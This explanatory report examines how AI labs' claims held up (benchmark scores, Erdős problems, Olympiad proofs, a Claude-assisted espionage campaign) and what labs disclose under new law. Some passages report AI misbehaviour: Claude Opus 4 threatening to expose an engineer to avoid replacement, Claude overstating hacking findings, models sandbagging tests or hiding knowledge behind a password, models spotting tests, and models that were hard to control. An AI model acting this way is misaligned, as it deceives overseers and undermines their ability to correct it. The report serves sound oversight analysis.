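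Meta's Llama 4 benefited from a test that rewards pleasing answers. Visitors to the website LMArena compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. If a change of style raises a model's share of votes against an equally rated rival from 50 to 55 per cent, its score rises by about 35 points.

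In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena then complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch message, also quoted by Willison, did mention an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily assume it was much like the one they could download. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons that voters had judged, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The ordinary version ranked around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

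In October 2025 OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim had grown from the mathematician Mark Sellke's statement that the problems were "listed as open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site means that he doesn't know of a solution.

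Some critics then went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". Finding papers that the site's own curator had missed is useful work, and the mistake was in Weil's description of it. The episode was also very little evidence of what later models would be able to do.

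### Mathematical claims that survived the doubts

Sceptics had good reasons to question OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On 19 July the company announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had chosen the graders, and the contest's organisers hadn't supervised the attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results are hard to compare without knowing how much time, computing power and human help a model had. The best public model tested by MathArena, an academic project, had scored only 31 per cent, too low for a bronze medal.

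However, OpenAI had published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them, and they held up. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that its own model had received the same score from the Olympiad's official coordinators. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and reported that it had also solved five of the problems. Tao's warning was still sound, because outsiders never learned how much computing OpenAI had used. But the failures of public models did not disprove OpenAI's claim, because a different model had taken the test.

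In January 2026 GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, solved an Erdős problem for which mathematicians could find no earlier solution, the kind of result Weil had wrongly announced three months before. Another AI system turned its argument into a proof that a computer could check. Bloom's site now lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, and Epoch AI has made them into a formal benchmark.

Ten months later the results were far more important. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checkable proof of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns the limits of efficient calculation and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Checking a proof by computer doesn't establish that it is new, and OpenAI's mistake in October 2025 was about novelty, so someone still has to search the earlier literature.

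### The espionage report that lacked evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made only a few important decisions. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

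Security researchers wanted the evidence that companies usually include in reports on cyberattacks. Anthropic hadn't named any victims or published technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which other organisations could have used to search their own networks. It also hadn't given enough detail for outsiders to check the link to China or the estimate of Claude's share of the work. Shortly after publication, Anthropic corrected its figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

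In December an Anthropic representative answered questions at a hearing in the US House of Representatives. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so the testimony is some evidence, but it doesn't let outsiders repeat the investigation. Better support for the general claim came in autumn 2026, when many organisations reported attacks by AI agents. Those attacks make it more plausible that a state group had automated much of a campaign a year earlier, but they don't confirm who was responsible for that campaign or how much of the work Claude did.

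### Did the danger announced with Mythos arrive?

In November 2026 the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none relied on previously unknown flaws, the danger that Anthropic had stressed in April. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

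The attackers' methods were simple. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try lists of weak passwords. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting years of neglected maintenance rather than new memory-corruption bugs, a class that includes some of the best-known flaws Mythos found. AI could reveal in minutes a weakness that nobody had noticed for years.

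Simple attacks can still do serious harm. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, they told it to wait until they had time. Hackers also broke into Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though apparently without getting personal data. The size of the rise in attacks is hard to measure because the NCSC's latest annual count ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in that count, including 80 that it considered nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

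AI has also helped find flaws of the kind Anthropic warned about. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install patches after AI-assisted research found two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). The flaws might have let attackers control web servers without a password. The public heard about the discovery because defenders were fixing the flaws.

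Keeping Mythos private couldn't have prevented attacks that relied on free tools and weak passwords. This fits Clark's conclusion from GPT-2 that large-scale misuse depends heavily on the technology becoming easy to use. The restriction may still have been useful. Anthropic never offered Mythos to the public without safeguards, so nobody knows what attackers would have done with it. The NCSC can also count only the attacks that someone notices, and an intruder who uses a secret flaw may attract less attention than one who tries thousands of passwords.

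### What separates the claims that held up?

| Claim | What outsiders could check at the time | What emerged | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people spread fake text | A small version and selected samples | Misuse came, mostly with better models | Years |
| Gemini could follow a live scene | Google's explanation of the video | It had used stills and typed prompts | Days |
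| o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath | Very little | The public version solved about 10% | Four months |
| Llama 4 scored 1417 on LMArena | The scores, but not the customised model itself | The ordinary version ranked about 32nd | About a week |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The papers it had found | Other people had already solved them | Days |
| An OpenAI model reached Olympiad gold level | Its written proofs | The proofs held up and Google matched the score | Days |
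| AI proved VP ≠ VNP | The proofs, in a form a computer can check | The proofs are correct | Almost no time |
| Claude did most of the work in a spying campaign | Very little | AI-run attacks became common, but the details remain unconfirmed | Over a year so far |

Claims backed by finished work have held up best. Weil's claim about the Erdős problems was false, and it was refuted quickly because it was among the easiest to check. Warnings of danger are harder to check because the outcome depends on what attackers and defenders do, as well as on the model.

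In all four overstatements, someone at the company had already described the result more carefully. Google had explained its video, Mark Chen had mentioned the computing power used, Meta had called its model experimental, and Sellke had written "listed as open". People dropped or missed these qualifications as the claims spread. Readers can often correct a headline by finding the lab's most cautious published sentence about the same result.

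These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often labs exaggerate. Suppose labs make 100 claims and overstate ten. If newspapers cover half of the overstated claims but only one in 30 of the accurate ones, readers will hear about five failures and three successes, and may conclude that labs overstate most of their claims. Another bias favours the labs, because a false claim that nobody can check never becomes a famous failure. The four clear overstatements came from Google, OpenAI and Meta, but Anthropic's best-known claims are about secret flaws and attacks, so outsiders would find it much harder to expose an exaggeration.

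## What do labs keep quiet, and what must they disclose?

Labs mostly keep quiet about how they train their models, what their unreleased models can do and where their safeguards are weak. By December 2026, rules in California and the European Union required the largest developers to report some dangers, and New York's law was about to take effect. These rules penalize some false statements, but they let labs keep most capabilities secret. Only the European rules specify in much detail how thoroughly a lab must look for dangerous capabilities.

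### Why labs stay silent

The best-documented motive for withholding information is protecting methods from rivals. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report on Anthropic's rate of progress removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions were made because the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and publishing them could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

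McCandlish's second reason is a safety argument that also protects Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell from the redactions alone which reason mattered more. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that regulators shouldn't accept trade-secret claims at face value, because companies can use them to hide bias or poor work. The paper is about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but its remedy of giving different audiences different information would also suit AI labs. A regulator could read a redacted passage in full and judge whether it contains a valuable method or an embarrassing result, without revealing the method to competitors.

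Labs have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

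Ten days later Anthropic announced three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. Six METR employees have the highest level, which gives them access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

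A second motive is to avoid a finding that would oblige the lab to act, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR later found that the company's public August report "overall understates" how much its progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). None of this shows that Anthropic understated its progress on purpose. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, which may explain part of the difference between its account and METR's.

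A lab can also change the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protections, including early-warning tests, before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without publishing detailed warning tests for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website but left it out of the main list of revisions.

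Labs also stay silent to avoid helping attackers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing the filters and monitors that catch misuse can also expose weaknesses, though describing how a lab trains a model to behave well seldom does. Labs can still show their filters and monitors to trusted testers. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

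Fear of alarming people is the hardest motive for secrecy to document. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one fictional test, the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. Many people criticised Anthropic for what the tests revealed. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggested that other companies might respond by publishing less. It noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before Anthropic was criticised, so the criticism can't have caused them.

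### How weak testing hides a capability

A lab can hide a dangerous ability without making a false statement, by testing for it badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on a test, and pointed out that developers as well as models could have reasons for it, since a low score may keep regulators away. They instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering harmless ones normally. They also trained other models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, which a dishonest developer could withhold from an inspector.

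Most labs could understate a model's capabilities simply by limiting its attempts at each task. Suppose Larkfield's safety policy requires extra protections, costing £30 million, if a model can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If Larkfield allows one attempt per task, the model will solve about 20 per cent of them. If it allows five, and the attempts are independent, the model will solve about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Larkfield can truthfully report the 20 per cent result and avoid spending the £30 million.

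The same lab has the opposite incentive when it wants to impress customers. OpenAI, for example, gave o3 a great deal of computing power for a mathematics test. Readers can compare how hard a lab tried on the two kinds of test. If a model gets dozens of attempts and the best tools on a mathematics benchmark, but one attempt and no tools on a test for dangerous skills, a low score on the second test is weak evidence that the model lacks those skills.

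Seven of the twelve safety policies METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without that commitment, so a model could score below their thresholds only because the test was weak. A written commitment gives outsiders a standard to hold the seven labs to, though it doesn't prove that they test thoroughly.

Models that deliberately underperform are hard to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Further training on a single correct answer did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters more to a regulator who has to prove deception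 in court than to one who only wants to know what the model can do.

Even an honest lab may get misleading results, because a model that recognises a behaviour test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers who examined 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 of their abilities found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake.

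### The gap between internal and public models

METR's November report showed how much outsiders can miss by looking only at released models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. An earlier system card had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models.

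METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees answered the polls quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

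Anthropic kept Model 2 private, but its August risk report included some scores for it. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Outsiders can't tell from the score whether Anthropic kept the model private because it was specialised for internal work, because it was dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors catch up.

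According to the Axios report of 24 November, some employees feared that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, teaches it to cheat on them (Daily Sabah). They also feared that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Sources described internal tests in which controlling a model had been difficult or at times impossible (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and others were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

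Internal data can also make AI look weaker than people expect. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't published anything as detailed. A lab that says little about its internal models therefore isn't always hiding a more powerful system, and a lab that benefits from high expectations has a reason to withhold disappointing figures.

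Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information that labs should report about internal models:

| Category | Example of what to report | Why a lab might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Rivals learn what is coming |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Critics may think the share too low |
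| Safety measures | How the lab monitors the models and whether it has tried to fool the monitors | Attackers learn where to look |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and which uses the lab forbids | The rules may look inadequate |

They suggest updating the report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab significantly changes how it uses its models. They also admit that outsiders couldn't easily check the reports, and that a lab required to publish its findings might examine its own practices less closely.

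An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), suggested that developers share commercially sensitive details only with governments and share information about risks more widely. Only labs that contributed would receive other labs' risk information. This would give labs a reason to report, although the leading lab might decide that it had little to learn from the others.

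### When safeguards block the testers

Claude Fable 5 was available to the public in June 2026, but outsiders couldn't measure its full abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that filters checked each request for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. When the filters flagged a request, Anthropic's own apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a log rather than in the answer. Testers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal instead, unless they chose to have Opus answer.

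A tester could therefore count refusals as failures or count Opus's answers as Fable's. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when Vals AI counted Opus's answers. It scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th when Vals counted refusals as failures. Across the company's whole index, which contained few sensitive questions, the two scores differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

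Anthropic also kept users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to submit its secret questions on those terms. A benchmark loses its value if a developer can train on the questions, so the foundation had a good reason to refuse whether or not Anthropic would have trained on them.

The filters blocked testing most heavily in the subjects where Anthropic had made its most alarming claims. There is no sign that Anthropic designed them to keep testers out, and the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown suggests that Anthropic needed the filters. Tests without them would have shown what the underlying model could do, though not what customers were getting. Anthropic could also adjust the filters at any time, so a score from the filtered model might soon be out of date.

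### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November OpenAI published data about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Labs usually guard such data as trade secrets. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well successive models predicted the company's own code, which they hadn't trained on. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logs, as is usual, 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and 0.76 means about 2.1.

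METR could use these figures without access to any OpenAI model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have predicted a slowdown.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier period was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2's loss was almost the same as GPT-4's from nearly three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it.

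Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but the company also stood to gain. Its figures were impressive, and Pachocki proposed that all labs agree to limits based partly on the same measure, perplexity, which OpenAI knows well. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent figures from other labs.

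That month, OpenAI published numbers that anyone could analyse, but outsiders couldn't confirm them because the test used private code. Anthropic let METR examine the original data, but then removed much of what the public would have needed to follow METR's reasoning. An evaluator that could inspect OpenAI's measurements and publish the results would combine the outside scrutiny Anthropic allowed with the public results OpenAI provided.

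### What the law requires

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for lab employees to the Californian and European rules. A later version also covers New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. The table gives the main duties of the largest developers.

| Rules | What a lab must report, and to whom | What it may leave out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | To the public: a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model. To the state: quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | From public documents: trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation, including for false statements |
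| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Similar details | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements |
| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | To the EU's AI Office: a safety framework, a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. To the public: summaries where needed | From public summaries: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to official requests |

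California's SB 53 requires a lab that redacts a public document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The lab must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a statement doesn't break this rule if the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Larkfield could argue that this exception covers its 20 per cent hacking score, particularly if other labs also allowed one attempt per task.

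The European code deals with weak testing more directly. Labs that sign it agree to use the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must also give the AI Office the full model report, unless national security law requires redactions. That exception could matter for findings like the cryptographic weaknesses, which the US government may not want a lab to share abroad. The code is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

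The rules cover internal models unevenly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Act's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses only for its own work. The code requires a report on a released model to describe how the developer uses that model to build others. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which details about internal use a lab should disclose.

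At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the amount of the Californian fine, about every eight minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. A lab might treat the Californian fine as a small expense, but the loss of trust from being caught lying to the state could hurt it far more.

A federal law could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so labs still have to comply unless Congress overrides the laws or a court blocks them.

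### What changes when a lab sells shares

Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public in November. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, if it contains a materially false statement or omits something the law required. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend partly on how far the shares fall below the offering price. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's shares first fell below that price in early trading on the day Axios published its report. Investors would still need to find a misleading statement or omission in the filing.

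A lab takes less legal risk by staying silent in ordinary announcements after it has sold shares. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Suppose Larkfield sells shares and later learns that its best model has escaped from a test. It may have no duty under this rule to announce the escape, but if it tells investors that its containment "has performed well in testing", it has probably told a half-truth.

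US authorities have punished companies for "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a business uses AI or how well it works. In 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors by claiming that its voice assistant for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders needed human help. That year prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

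Those companies were accused of claiming too much, and investigators could compare their claims with simple internal records. It would be harder to bring a case against a lab for understating a model's abilities, because the lab could say its tests were inconclusive. Investors might still have a claim if the hidden ability later led to an accident or a shutdown ordered by the government, and the lab's shares fell.

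Broad warnings, like those about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's October filing, protect a company only if the problem they describe hasn't happened yet. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as hypothetical when it has already occurred. So a lab whose model has already escaped its controls would take a legal risk if it said only that a model could escape.

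Under a rule called Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts must usually make it public. The company can still brief a government, or a business partner that agrees to keep the information secret. A listed lab can therefore show a dangerous model to selected organisations, but an executive who privately hints at the model's abilities to a fund manager could break the rule.

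### Which incentives remain

The new rules make outright lies riskier for labs and ensure that officials hear about some dangers the public doesn't. They also make it harder for labs to keep employees quiet. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to journalists, as the sources for the Axios article did.

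Labs still have a commercial reason to stay quiet, because rivals can copy what they publish. Labs also don't have to report capabilities that pose no catastrophic risk, even if these would affect millions of jobs or transform a science. Outside Europe, the rules do little to make labs test more thoroughly. Suppose a thorough test would cost Larkfield £2 million and had an even chance of showing that the model needed the £30 million of extra protections. The expected cost is £17 million (2 + 0.5 × 30). A weak test certain to miss the danger would cost £500,000, so Larkfield could expect to save £16.5 million by choosing it. If a regulator caught one weak test in ten, the fine would have to exceed £165 million to remove that advantage. A regulator that sent in its own testers wouldn't need such a large fine, because Larkfield could no longer choose the weaker test.
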